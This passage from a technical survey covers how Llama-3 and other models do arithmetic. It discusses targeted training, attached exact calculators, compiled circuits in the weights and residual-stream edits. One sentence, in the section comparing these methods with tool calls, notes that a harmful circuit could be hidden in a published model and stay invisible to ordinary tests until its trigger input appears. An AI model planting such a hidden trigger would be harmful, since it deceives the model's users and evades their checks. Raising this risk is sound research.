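Restricting training to the located components made almost no difference. Targeted and unrestricted training never differed by more than 1.2 points, while scores varied by up to 1.5 points between repeated runs. Side effects were also similar, with both versions changing scores on four tests of other abilities by between -0.6 and +2.0 points. Targeted training did reduce side effects in one case, when Prakash and colleagues used a cruder method of finding the decisive word. Unrestricted training then lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a trivia test by 4.0 points, and targeted training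 lowered it by only 0.4.

Finding the right word mattered more. With the cruder method, targeted training raised Gemma-2-2B's score by 2.9 points instead of 11.4. The test problems used the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so part of every gain may come from familiarity with the templates.

Sparse training can work without first locating the components that do arithmetic. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) trains only the feedforward weights that are largest after a mathematical simplification of the weight matrices. It reports that LLaMA-2-7B trained this way averaged 73.3% on seven sets of mathematical problems, compared with 72.8% for training the whole model and 72.9% for LoRA. None of these studies trained a random selection of the same size as the located one, which would be the fairest test of whether location matters.

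### What editing stored facts suggests

The doubt about location goes back to work on facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether a model is easiest to edit where it stores the information. They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it knew, such as the location of a city. To locate a fact, they added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, restored the clean activations in a few feedforward layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. To edit it, they changed the down vectors of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer, and scored the result as

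```
rewrite score = (p_after - p_before) / (1 - p_before)
```

Here p is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the localisation result for each fact raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, the standard layer for this method, facts with a stronger localisation signal were slightly harder to edit. Average scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for localisation to explain. These high scores cannot fully explain the result, because localisation also added little with other editing methods and measures of success. The same was true when the aim was to strengthen a fact the model already knew, which is the closest parallel to strengthening a correct sum.

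Hase and colleagues caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently from facts. An edit to a fact has to produce one chosen answer, which any layer that can write to the residual stream can supply. But a repair to addition has to change the calculation itself, because it must work for thousands of pairs of numbers that were not in the training.

Even so, the arithmetic results agree. In Llama-7B, the important heads were in layers 14 to 17 and the important neurons were in later layers, yet training worked best in layers 1 to 9. This may be because an early change can affect everything after it. In LLaMA2-7B, also training the layers that calculate brought little extra gain, and Prakash and colleagues found almost no extra gain from selecting components. The pruning test on Llama-7B shows that the location results do predict which parts a model needs, but they predict much less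 well where training will improve it.

### The missing experiment in Llama-3

No published experiment appears to edit the weights of individual arithmetic neurons in Llama-3. Du, Naganna, Feucht and their colleagues all changed activations, and Yan changed the residual stream at the last position. Christ and colleagues changed weights in Llama-3.1-8B, but these were scattered single weights that they chose using word problems. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes training only a small set of "keystone" neurons in the same model, but the 10,000 training examples cover mathematical reasoning in general.

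The experiment would take little compute, because the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues selected for each operator hold about 39 million weights, or 0.5% of Llama-3-8B. A researcher could train only these weights on some of the 2,520 multiplications that Naganna and colleagues used, then test the model on unseen products written as symbols, code and words. Repeating the training on 3,200 random but equally active neurons, and on LoRA matrices in an early layer, would show whether locating the neurons helps. The test needs unseen products because the model could otherwise improve by memorising the answers to the 621 multiplications it got wrong.

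Since the autumn of 2026, researchers have also had language models edit the weights of other models directly. In the best-known result, Takehi and colleagues reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B from 7.9% to 48.1% on 500 competition problems by editing 0.016% of its weights. The gain probably has little to do with arithmetic. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes what appears to be the same edit, which removed one direction from two feedforward layers to stop a small model from looping in its reasoning. Such successes are not yet routine. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading models on 42 tasks of this kind and concluded that these models cannot yet patch language models.

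Writing new circuits into the weights has worked far better for arithmetic than adjusting the old ones. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, used a compiler to put exact arithmetic circuits into two small models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training examples. The circuits take up less than 0.06% of the weights. With them, the models reached 99.2% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% after LoRA training on 12,800 examples. Sah did not need to know which neurons the models already used for arithmetic, because the new circuits do the calculation.

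## Attaching an exact calculator to the model

Researchers have tried an approach on Llama-3 that is less invasive than Sah's compiled circuits. They leave the model's weights unchanged and attach an exact module, which computes by fixed rules as a pocket calculator does. The module works during the same pass in which the model would otherwise predict the answer.

Any processor can multiply two seven-digit numbers correctly, while Llama-3-8B often fails on far smaller ones. The model is better at tasks a calculator can't do, such as recognizing that the next step in a word problem about video games is a multiplication. An exact calculator also removes the carry problem in long sums, because it computes the whole result before the model writes the first token.

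Once an exact module does the arithmetic, the hard part is connecting it to the model. The numbers have to reach the module, something has to choose the operation, the result has to get into the model's output, and the module must do nothing when the text doesn't call for a calculation.

### OccamLLM: choosing an operation from the model's vectors

In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024) attached a module to the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, without training any of Llama's own weights.

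An ordinary program, the parser, picks out the most recent numbers in the text as the calculator's inputs. Because it reads the digits directly, it avoids the errors that can arise when researchers decode a calculator's inputs from a frozen model's activations.

The calculation happens in OccamNet, a small network that has ten functions where other networks have neurons: the four basic operations, square root, power, natural logarithm, exponential, sine and cosine. Its weights set the probability that each function receives a particular number and that the output comes from a particular function. For two numbers x1 and x2, the probability of multiplying them is

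```
P(x1 × x2) = P(output takes ×) × P(first input takes x1) × P(second input takes x2)
```

If the three factors are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the function's probability is about 0.91. In use, the system runs only the function with the highest probability, so the calculator returns the same product whether that probability is 0.91 or 0.51. Noise in the model's vectors can spoil a carry in the model's own sums, but it affects the calculator's answer only if it changes which function has the highest probability.

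A small network called a decoder sets OccamNet's weights afresh at every token, using the residual stream after every layer of Llama:

```
OccamNet weights = MLP(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + ... + w_L h_L) + W*
```

Here h_j is the vector after layer j at the current position, and the learned weight w_j sets how much that layer counts. The MLP has 64 hidden units, and W* is a fixed set of starting values that makes all functions about equally likely. A switch of the same design outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the system adds OccamNet's result to the text, and otherwise it adds Llama's own next token.

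### One multiplication, step by step

One of the test problems says that Mike has 29 video games, that 8 don't work, and that he sells the others for 73.57 each. Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own correctly found 21 working games, then wrote that 21 × 73.57 is 1549.17. With the module attached, the same step goes like this:

1. Llama writes its reasoning as usual, up to "21 (working games) × 73.57 (price per game) =".
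2. At the equals sign, the switch outputs a number above 0.5.
3. The parser skips the words in brackets and passes 21 and 73.57 to OccamNet.
4. The decoder sets OccamNet's weights from Llama's vectors at the equals sign, and multiplication gets the highest probability.
5. OccamNet returns 1544.97, which is correct.
6. The system writes this number into the text, followed by line breaks, because Llama otherwise sometimes adds more digits to it.
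7. Llama reads the longer text and continues.

The arithmetic neurons in the later layers still run at the equals sign, but the system discards the token they favour.

To train the decoder, Dugan and colleagues generated 80,000 problems, with whole numbers no larger than 20,000. They supplied the answer to each problem but not the operation. At each training step they sampled 1,000 functions f from OccamNet and reduced

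```
loss = - (sum of R(f) × log P(f)) / (sum of R(f))
```

R(f) is 1 if the function f gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, so training raises the probability of functions that give the right answer. For the numbers 2 and 2, addition and multiplication both give 4 and both are rewarded, but over thousands of random pairs only the right operation is rewarded consistently. The switch was trained separately on 50,000 examples with a label for every token. Many of these combine 43 handwritten cases that show when the module should not be used.

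### What the 100% covers

The main test used random seven-digit integers, positive and negative (only positive ones for square roots). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Operation | OccamLLM, 8B or 70B | Llama 3 8B Instruct alone | GPT-4o | GPT-4o running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 | 44.9 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Subtraction | 100 | 34.4 | 85.6 | 99.5 |
| Multiplication | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
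| Division | 100 | 35.3 | 38.6 | 100 |
| Square root | 100 | 0 | 18.6 | 100 |

OccamLLM made no errors on 9,000 problems, which included logarithms, exponentials, sines and cosines. But each prompt stated the operation and contained only the numbers needed for the calculation, so the parser could not pick the wrong ones. The decoder never has to read the digits, so numbers far longer than those in training cause no trouble. The score is good evidence that Llama 3's vectors reliably identify the operation, but it gives almost no information about how well Llama calculates.

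Dugan and colleagues also found that the decoder, when trained only on numerical expressions, did about as well on word problems as a version that had trained on word problems. This fits with the finding by Naganna and colleagues that Llama-3-8B uses many of the same neurons for sums written in symbols, code and words.

Solving full word problems is harder because the module has to act at the right moments. On word problems that Dugan and colleagues had altered to include awkward decimals, the 8B system scored more than 40 points above Llama 3 8B alone and nearly 10 points above GPT-4o running code. On GSM8K and Single Eq, where the arithmetic is easier, it did noticeably worse than Llama alone.

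Dugan and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the switch. Llama often writes phrases such as "multiplying by 3/4 gives" or "5% of this gives", which need two operations, while their OccamNet can do only one at a time. If the switch selects OccamNet anyway, an exactly computed but irrelevant number replaces one that Llama might have got right. They trained the switch to leave such expressions to Llama, along with sums of three numbers such as 3 + 5 + 7, but the training data had too few examples of the phrases in these two sets.

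A deeper OccamNet can do up to three operations in one step. It was right on 99.9% of problems with one operation, 98.2% with two and 96.1% with three, compared with 78.1%, 57.8% and 40.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Since OccamNet's functions are exact, its errors probably come from choosing the wrong combination of them, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of operations. Dugan and colleagues did not build a switch for this version, so its behaviour in longer texts is unknown.

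### The Integrated Gated Calculator: a result in the residual stream

OccamLLM reads numbers from the text and writes a number back. The module in *IGC*, by Florian Dietz and Dietrich Klakow of Saarland University, reads from and writes to the residual stream instead. It sits after layer 1 of an instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B and has 17 million weights, about 0.2% as many as the model. Dietz and Klakow trained only those weights. They tried several layers, and early ones worked best.

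Take the question "What is 324 times 87332?" The module waits until the marker at which the chat passes from the user to the model. At that token, an attention step searches the question for the two numbers and the operator. For each of ten digit places in each number, it outputs probabilities for eleven symbols: the ten digits and a placeholder for an empty place. The digits start from the left:

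```
324    ->  324*******
87332  ->  87332*****
```

Lining numbers up on the left suits Llama's tokenizer, which splits 87332 into 873 and 32, so a number's first token always falls within the first three places. When Dietz and Klakow lined the numbers up on the right, as in written arithmetic, training often failed.

The calculator takes the most probable symbol for each place, converts the symbols into two integers, computes all four operations on the graphics processor and keeps the result that matches the operator. Here the result is 28,295,568. The module stores its digits and uses them to change the vector of each later token. Layers 2 to 31 then have to turn those vectors into the tokens 282, 955 and 68. A learned gate scales the change for each token, and gates near zero keep the module from interfering with questions that have nothing to do with arithmetic.

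Picking one symbol for each place is a discrete choice, so the gradient cannot pass through the calculator to the part that reads the question. OccamLLM handles this kind of problem by sampling. Dietz and Klakow instead gave the reading part the correct operands and operator for every training example, and gave the writing part the correct results. A script can produce these labels for fixed question templates, but free text would need another source. Training used 10,000 examples and took two to four days on one GPU.

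Dietz and Klakow tested the model on BIG-bench Arithmetic, a public benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. PaLM, a Google model that the paper lists at 535 billion weights, saw at most a few solved examples before answering. The fairer comparison is therefore with the adapter, a conventional add-on of the same size, without a calculator, that they trained on the same data.

| Operation | IGC | Adapter of the same size | PaLM |
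|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Subtraction | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 99% | 22% | 91% |
| Division | 98% | 75% | 97% |

The remaining errors probably occur before or after the calculation, in reading the digits or turning the result into tokens. Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score for division to test problems that differ from the training problems. They also tried a hybrid that let some information bypass the calculator along a path trained in the usual way. It did worse than the pure module, perhaps because the bypass learned faster and generalised badly. This supports keeping the calculation separate from the model's learned behaviour.

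The design has narrower uses than OccamLLM's. The calculator handles at most ten digits, although 99% of the numbers in the competition problems in MATH have four or fewer. It also works only with whole numbers and runs only once, at the start of the reply. As tested, it would not compute 21 × 73.57 in the problem about Mike's games, because the calculation includes a decimal and appears partway through the answer. Dietz and Klakow report no interference on tasks without arithmetic, but the prompts in that check were easy to recognise, and the paper leaves word problems to future work.

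### Setting the weights by construction

A transformer's own layers can also calculate exactly if someone works out suitable weights by hand or with a compiler, without training. Llama's gated neurons are well suited to this because two of them can multiply. For the SiLU function, SiLU(u) - SiLU(-u) = u, so if one neuron has gate product u and up product v, and another has -u and -v, their activations add up to

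```
SiLU(u) × v + SiLU(-u) × (-v) = u × v
```

With u = 3 and v = -2, the activations are about -5.72 and -0.28, and the sum is exactly -6.

In a real model, a rescaling step before each layer prevents this from working. It multiplies the whole vector by a factor that varies more than 250-fold between tokens, according to Sah, so the neurons would return the product multiplied by the square of an unknown number. Sah's circuits carry a reference value alongside every quantity. The rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, and a bank of neurons cancels that factor by dividing the quantity by its reference value.

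Choosing weights this way is an older idea. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes how a transformer with specially chosen weights, run in a loop, can execute programs given as input. *ALTA*, a language and compiler from Google DeepMind, turns symbolic programs into transformer weights so that researchers can study what transformers can represent.

The best-known recent example comes from Percepta, a company that the investment firm General Catalyst announced in October 2025, according to Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026). Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which programmers can translate C code. To add 3 and 5, the program is

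```
i32.const 3
i32.const 5
i32.add
output
```

The transformer then writes out the execution token by token. It puts 3 and 5 on a stack, replaces them with 8, outputs 8 and stops. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

To run a program, the transformer must often look up the value it last stored at some address. Suppose the value at address j has the two-number key (2j, -j²), and the query for address i is (i, 1). Attention scores each key by the inner product,

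```
2ij - j² = i² - (i - j)²
```

which is highest when j equals i. Because each key has only two numbers, it is a point in a plane, and the best match always lies on the outer edge of the set of points. A search along that edge takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens so far, whereas ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier token. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and the solution of a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

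The transformer containing this computer is not a language model and holds no knowledge of ordinary language. It has 7 layers and vectors of 36 numbers, for a total of about 64,000 weights excluding its vocabulary tables. Tzamos lists pairing it with a slower, more general model as one future use. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) checks Percepta's claims, accepts that such computers are possible, and considers what they are good for.

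Sah's circuits are built into general language models. Adding them to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B widens its vectors from 2,560 numbers to 3,700. The circuits compute only in the added entries, so the original weights continue to handle language. They stayed inactive on all 10,534 test texts that should not have triggered them, and both models did as well on GSM8K and other tests as before. Storing the wider model in full nearly doubled Granite's memory use. Running the circuits separately in a compact form kept the increase to about 15%, though Granite still took 36% longer to process a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

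One of Sah's failures matters for any attempt to attach a calculator to Llama-3, because Granite and Llama-3 both write numbers in tokens of up to three digits. An early version of the circuits wrote one digit per token, and Granite's score on 60 GSM8K problems fell from 68% to 37%. The arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, but Granite could not properly read numbers in a form it never normally writes. The score recovered once the circuits wrote digits in the usual groups.

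No published work appears to have placed compiled arithmetic inside a pretrained Llama-3. Sah used Granite and Qwen, and the reference list of *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) includes two similar projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, whose names suggest they also use Qwen. Llama-3 shares Granite's gated neurons, position encoding and three-digit tokens, so the method would probably work on it too. The exact modules tested on Llama-3 so far are add-ons such as OccamLLM and the IGC.

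### Compared with an ordinary tool call

Language models usually get exact results in a simpler way. The model writes an expression or a short program, and the software around it pauses the generation, runs the expression or program in an ordinary calculator or interpreter, and inserts the result into the text. OccamLLM also passes numbers to a conventional program and inserts the result, but a signal in the model's vectors triggers the call, so the model doesn't have to write it out.

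| | OccamLLM | IGC | Sah's circuits | Calculator or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | ten functions, one at a time | + − × ÷ | + − × | whatever the program offers |
| Length of numbers | tested at seven digits | up to ten digits | six digits, products up to seven | as long as needed |
| Extra tokens for each result | none | none | none | the text of the call |
| Work for each new model | train decoder and switch | train the module | compile again | a prompt, or training in tool use |

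An attached calculator most clearly saves tokens. GPT-4o wrote more than 54 tokens on average to answer one of the short problems with code, while OccamLLM had the answer after its first pass. But Dugan and colleagues had told GPT-4o to write and run code. A call to a plain calculator needs little more than "21*73.57", and neither they nor Dietz and Klakow timed their modules against one. Dugan and colleagues also point out that running whatever code a model writes is a security risk, but a calculator that accepts only numbers and operators avoids most of that risk.

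Bare sums don't need the model at all. Sah also tested a short Python program that recognises an arithmetic problem in the text and computes the answer, and it got every problem right without adding any weights. Sah's case for compiled circuits is strongest where an organisation does not allow a model to run external code. Sah acknowledges that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model in the same way, and that ordinary tests would not reveal it until they included the input that triggers it.

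An internal module takes more work to maintain than a calculator tool. Its decoder fits one model's vectors, so a new Llama version needs a new decoder, whereas the same tool works with every model. The software that runs the model also has to support the module. Dugan and colleagues warn that OccamLLM may not work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens ahead. Adding an operation to the module requires more training or a new circuit, while adding one to a tool takes a few lines of code.

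Both approaches depend on the model recognising when to calculate. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with access to an exact arithmetic tool. With four examples in its prompt, the model used the tool in 81% of the cases that needed it. Training raised this to 99%, but the model's score on fresh GSM8K problems fell by 5.8 points. The score also fell on problems where it did not use the tool, so the training seems to have damaged its reasoning in general. OccamLLM's scores on GSM8K were weaker because its calculator, though exact, ran at the wrong moments.

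The need for such modules also depends on the model. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits, and let them write out their steps. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Exact modules are therefore most useful for small models like Llama-3-8B, or where writing out the steps takes too long.

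The parts of OccamLLM that choose an operation and the parts of the IGC that read and write digits have been scored only on samples, so neither is guaranteed to be correct. Mohsenvand obtained a guarantee by limiting what the network sees. In Sketchpad, Qwen3.5-0.8B does column arithmetic on an external sheet, reading only three cells at each step, with no access to its earlier steps. Only 2,446 such views can occur in the procedures it uses, and it answered all of them correctly on the laptop that ran it. Its sums are therefore exact at any length, as long as the surrounding software moves the view correctly. The method is slow, though, taking about a tenth of a second per step and a median of two seconds for a sum of up to 20 digits.

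## Writing an exact result back into a frozen Llama model

The most direct replacement for the arithmetic neurons would keep Llama frozen (its weights unchanged), compute the sum in ordinary code, and add the result to the residual stream where the neurons would have written it. The later layers would then use the result as if the model had computed it. The IGC comes close to this, but it needs 17 million trained weights to convert its result into a form the later layers can use.

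*Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a June 2026 draft by the developer Alvaro Videla, describes Rune, a project that tried to write exact results back into Llama-3.1-8B without changing the model. Hackaday's *How LLMs Can Be Assisted to Do Arithmetic Correctly* (2026) quotes the project's description of itself as "a mechanism-aware JIT compilation project". A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates parts of a program into faster code while the program runs. Rune was meant to recognise the model's arithmetic mechanism during a run, replace the unreliable part with an exact computation, and let the model continue. Videla's draft, the only source for this account, reports that reading the problem out of the model worked fairly well but writing the answer back in did not.

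### Calculator inputs from the activations

For the question "What is the gcd of 84 and 36?" (gcd is the greatest common divisor), a normal tool finds the operation and the two numbers in the text. Rune's software must not read the text, search it for patterns, or receive the operands or the answer from the test program. It may use only the activations and the token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. It works in four steps:

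1. A gate reads the activations and decides whether the prompt asks for a calculation.
2. A second readout identifies the operation.
3. At layer 22, the software uses attention to select the vectors that hold the operands, and a probe decodes them in chunks of up to three digits.
4. Python computes the answer, here 12.

Videla chose layer 22 because reading the numbers at their own positions in the first layers would be much the same as reading the text. OccamLLM, by contrast, takes the operation from the activations but the numbers from the text.

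Llama-3 has one token for each number up to 999, so the software could break the rule by looking up token IDs, which identify these numbers as surely as the text does. To check that it didn't, Videla replayed 15,558 stored runs without the prompt text, the decoded tokens or the answers. Every run gave the same result as before.

The table gives the percentage of exact answers for whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. The figures for the model alone are calculated from the gains Videla reports. The last two columns cover only the question forms that Rune supports from the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset, a public collection of school-style problems.

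| Operation | Rune | Llama alone | Rune, DeepMind questions | Llama alone, DeepMind questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 86.5 | 1.3 | | |
| Division with remainder | 90.9 | 21.6 | 99.2 | 18.2 |
| Least common multiple (lcm) | 96.9 | 0.3 | 98.0 | 1.2 |
| Greatest common divisor (gcd) | 92.2 | 32.8 | 100 | 49.8 |

Since Python does not miscalculate, the remaining errors must come from the gate or the readouts. An ordinary parser with a calculator would get nearly all of these questions right. The web companion to *Arithmetic Without Numbers* acknowledges that this approach is "hard to beat" if right answers are the only goal. Rune's results are better read as evidence that the problem can still be recovered from the model when the model's own answer is wrong.

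In testing, Rune never called the calculator when it shouldn't have. The test prompts included quoted arithmetic, invoices, tables and instructions not to compute, and a separate audit added 10,200 more. Because the audit found no false calls, the false-call rate on similar text is probably below 0.03%. But Videla wrote these prompts for the project, and points out that independently written ones would be a stronger test.

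Earlier versions had failed such tests. *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?*, another draft about Rune, reports that some probes seemed to recognise the operation but had actually learned the wording, because "What is the product of" and "multiply" produce different activations. Some versions also fired on quoted expressions.

Videla also copied operand chunks from one run into another, and the decoded numbers and Python's answer changed to match the copied chunks. This is weaker causal evidence than it sounds, because the readout takes its input from those chunks and its output should change with them whether or not the model uses them for its own calculation.

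The operand readout did not transfer to Qwen, where it never recovered the correct pair of numbers at any position Videla sampled. He attributes this to the two models' different internal geometry. The tokenizer may also contribute, because Qwen splits numbers into single digits and has no three-digit chunks to decode.

### Readable and writable variables

Videla then wrote corrected answers into the residual stream at a single place. These edits were no more accurate than raising the logit of the right token, and they disturbed the model's other behaviour more. When an answer took several tokens, forcing the first token often led to a better completion than editing the residual stream. The edit did not help even on additions, which the model handles well. Videla concludes that a variable that can be read from the model cannot necessarily be changed by writing to it.

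A variable is readable if a probe can recover its value from the residual stream, and writable if someone can change that value so that later layers use the new one and everything else stays the same. A variable can be readable without being writable. Suppose a model stores a sum v and an unrelated quantity u in two entries, as (v, v + u). With v = 14 and u = 3, the entries are (14, 17), and a probe that reads the first entry recovers the sum perfectly. The obvious way to change the sum to 15 is to add 1 to that entry, giving (15, 17). The probe now reads 15, but a later layer that computes u by subtracting the first entry from the second gets 2 instead of 3. The correct edit adds 1 to both entries, but the probe doesn't show that the second entry has to change.

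Long answers add another difficulty because several chunks share one vector. Videla measured the smallest angle between the directions that hold neighbouring three-digit chunks of a subtraction result. The angle between the third and fourth chunks was 67.4° for 12-digit answers and 58.8° for 14-digit answers. An edit to one chunk would leave the other unchanged if the directions were at right angles, but at 58.8° an edit along the closest direction spills about half its strength (cos 58.8° ≈ 0.52) into the neighbouring chunk. The chunks in the 12-digit answers were still easy to read, with R² of about 0.96 for the first and 0.92 for the fourth.

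Correcting the output token avoids these problems. Once the right token is in the text, the model processes it like any other token, as it did throughout training. An edit to the residual stream is worthwhile only if it works at least as well.

### Designing a substitute for the 28 neurons

Videla's edits failed, but he tried only a few simple ones, so a better edit might still work. Feucht and colleagues have described much of the code that the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B write, but no published work appears to have replaced those neurons with an exact calculation. The design below is untested and based on reasoning from published measurements.

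The substitute needs the two operands, and it has to write the angle of their sum on each of the six circles. For 67 + 59 = 126, the exact values are:

| Period | Remainder of 126 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 6 | 216° | -0.809 | -0.588 |
| 20 | 6 | 108° | -0.309 | 0.951 |
| 50 | 26 | 187.2° | -0.992 | -0.125 |
| 100 | 26 | 93.6° | -0.063 | 0.998 |

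The code then turns off the 28 neurons at the last position and adds this vector in their place:

```
written = m + sum over T of  r_T × (cos θ_T × c_T + sin θ_T × s_T)
θ_T     = 360° × (a + b) / T
```

Here c_T and s_T are the directions in the residual stream for the cosine and sine of period T, r_T is the radius of the circle, and m is the constant part of the neurons' output, which later layers may rely on.

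This version has two faults, both visible in published measurements. The first is the radius, which is the same everywhere on a perfect circle. Feucht and colleagues found that for "four hours after 18:00" the neurons with periods 50 and 100 wrote almost nothing, so a full-strength arrow on those circles would give the later layers a signal they do not normally get for a small sum.

The other fault is that the vector in the table could equally represent 26, because 26 and 126 have the same angles on all six circles. A circle with period 200 would separate them, with 126 at 226.8° and 26 at 46.8°. Feucht and colleagues searched only for periods up to 150, so they could not have found one. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons raise and lower the logits of number tokens with a period of 200, and they suggest that this separates results below 100 from those above.

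Llama must have some way of telling 26 from 126 in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the 16 sum directions, the swap worked in 96.6% of plain additions, with sums up to 200. If those directions had held only the six circles, the model would often have confused 26 with 126. The circles need only 11 directions (one for period 2 and two for each of the others), which leaves five that could hold the size of the number.

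### Writing measured values instead of ideal circles

The substitute can avoid both faults by writing values that the model itself produces. For each sum from 2 to 200, a researcher would run the additions that the model answers correctly and average its readings along the 16 directions. The resulting table t has 199 rows of 16 numbers, or 3,184 in all. During a run, the code computes a + b, looks up the row, and overwrites the old reading just after layer 18:

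```
h_new = h + R (t(a + b) - Rᵀh)
```

R holds the 16 directions. This is the same swap that Feucht and colleagues used, except that a stored average replaces the reading from a second run.

The published tests favour this version. In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) repeated the steering experiment, which writes ideal angles along the probes' directions, on Llama-3.1-8B. This moved the answer to the target in 60% of additions, compared with 4% by chance. Swapping real values worked in 96.6%, though over a different range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at the last position with a fitted helix for a + b. In some layers of GPT-J, the helix did better than the 27 directions along which the vectors vary most, but it worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B.

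Overwriting the whole vector works even more reliably. Yan copied the vector at the last position from one three-digit addition to another in Llama-3-8B, and from layer 17 on (counting from 1) the model gave the other problem's answer essentially every time. A table of such vectors for every sum up to 999 would hold about 4 million numbers. But overwriting the vector would erase whatever else the position holds, such as information about the surrounding text, and Yan's test used the same wording for both prompts. Digit edits that Yan learned from one wording worked about as well on two other wordings but much worse on a third.

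### Getting the operands

Exact addition gives the right answer only if the operands are read correctly. Reading them from the input to layer 18's feedforward network looks unpromising, because the model has already begun to mix them by then.

Probes at the numbers' own positions would do better, but they would have to be very accurate. Llama-3.1-8B solves 94.6% of additions with numbers up to 100. If the probes' errors on the two operands were independent, they would have to read each operand correctly about 97.3% of the time to match that (0.973 × 0.973 ≈ 0.947).

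Code can read operands up to 999 exactly from their token IDs. Rune's rule forbids this, but a substitute built for accuracy need not follow that rule. However, once the code has added the two numbers, it could output the answer's token directly.

### What the later layers do with the old sum

Early mixing also means that part of the model's own sum may be in the residual stream before the 28 neurons act. If the code replaced only their output, a correct 126 would be added to a partial and possibly wrong sum. The overwriting formula removes the old reading only from the 16 directions.

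Yudin found that the model also holds the sum outside the probe directions. Removing the 12 probe directions for the six circles at layer 18 lowered addition accuracy only from 92% to 86%. New probes trained on what was left found usable circles in two more rounds, so about 36 directions had to be removed before the probes found no more. Yudin therefore describes the calculator as a set of redundant copies in layers 18 to 22.

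The evidence for separate copies in each layer is mixed. Removing the circles from layer 18, 19 or 20 alone cut accuracy on weekday questions from 69% to about 25%, which is odd if the other layers hold copies. Removing them from all eight layers from 15 to 22 left accuracy at 29%, no lower than removing them from a single layer. In the first experiment, removing 12 directions at layer 18 lowered the same score only to 67%. Yudin does not reconcile these results, but all of them indicate that the circles at layer 18 are not the only source of the answer.

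Writing the new sum into several layers at once made the results worse when Yudin tried it with the steering method. The success rate on weekday questions fell from 44% with one layer to 6% with five, and on months from 60% to 0%. Each layer received a push at ten times the natural radius, and the pushes added up to vectors far outside the range that occurs in training. At a single layer, a factor of five worked better than ten. A substitute that writes measured values at natural strength might be safe in several layers, but this would need testing.

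### How much there is to gain

Even writing the result back perfectly would correct only errors that start in or before layer 18. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that over 70% of wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or too low. The answers that were 10 too low did not come mainly from sums that need a carry, contrary to their hypothesis that the model was failing to carry. They suspect the errors arise when the model turns the helix into logits, a step that an exact helix would not repair.

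Month questions provide a more direct test in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues copied sums from plain additions into these questions, which amounts to supplying the right sum from outside. The model then named the right month about as often as it does unaided, and it failed on the same large sums. Its unaided accuracy is 68% for sums between 12 and 24 and 31% for larger sums. An exact adder in layer 18 would therefore not fix most of these errors.

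The model already gets 94.6% of plain additions with numbers up to 100 right, so there is little to correct. If the substitute wrote in its results as reliably as the swaps worked, which was 96.6% of the time, accuracy would rise by two points. That estimate is probably too high, because the swap tests used only problems that the model already solves.

Multiplication is where a substitute could help, since Llama-3-8B gets about a quarter of products up to 999 wrong when they are written in symbols. The code can compute a product as easily as a sum, and the later layers might be able to use it in the same form. A simple test would copy the activations along the sum directions from "70 + 62 =" into "11 × 12 =", and do the same for other multiplications that the model gets wrong. If the model answers 132, exact results for more than addition could be written in at layer 18, though larger products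 would need new directions fitted on results up to 999.

Any such test should include a comparison with simply raising the correct token's logit, which Rune's edits failed. It should also measure more than arithmetic. An early version of Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter for Qwen changed how well the model predicted ordinary text by only 0.65%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points. Mohsenvand solved this with a switch that multiplies the adapter's contribution by zero when the model isn't calculating, which restores the original model exactly. The same switch would work for a substitute in layer 18, provided that something like Rune's gate reliably controls when the substitute is on.
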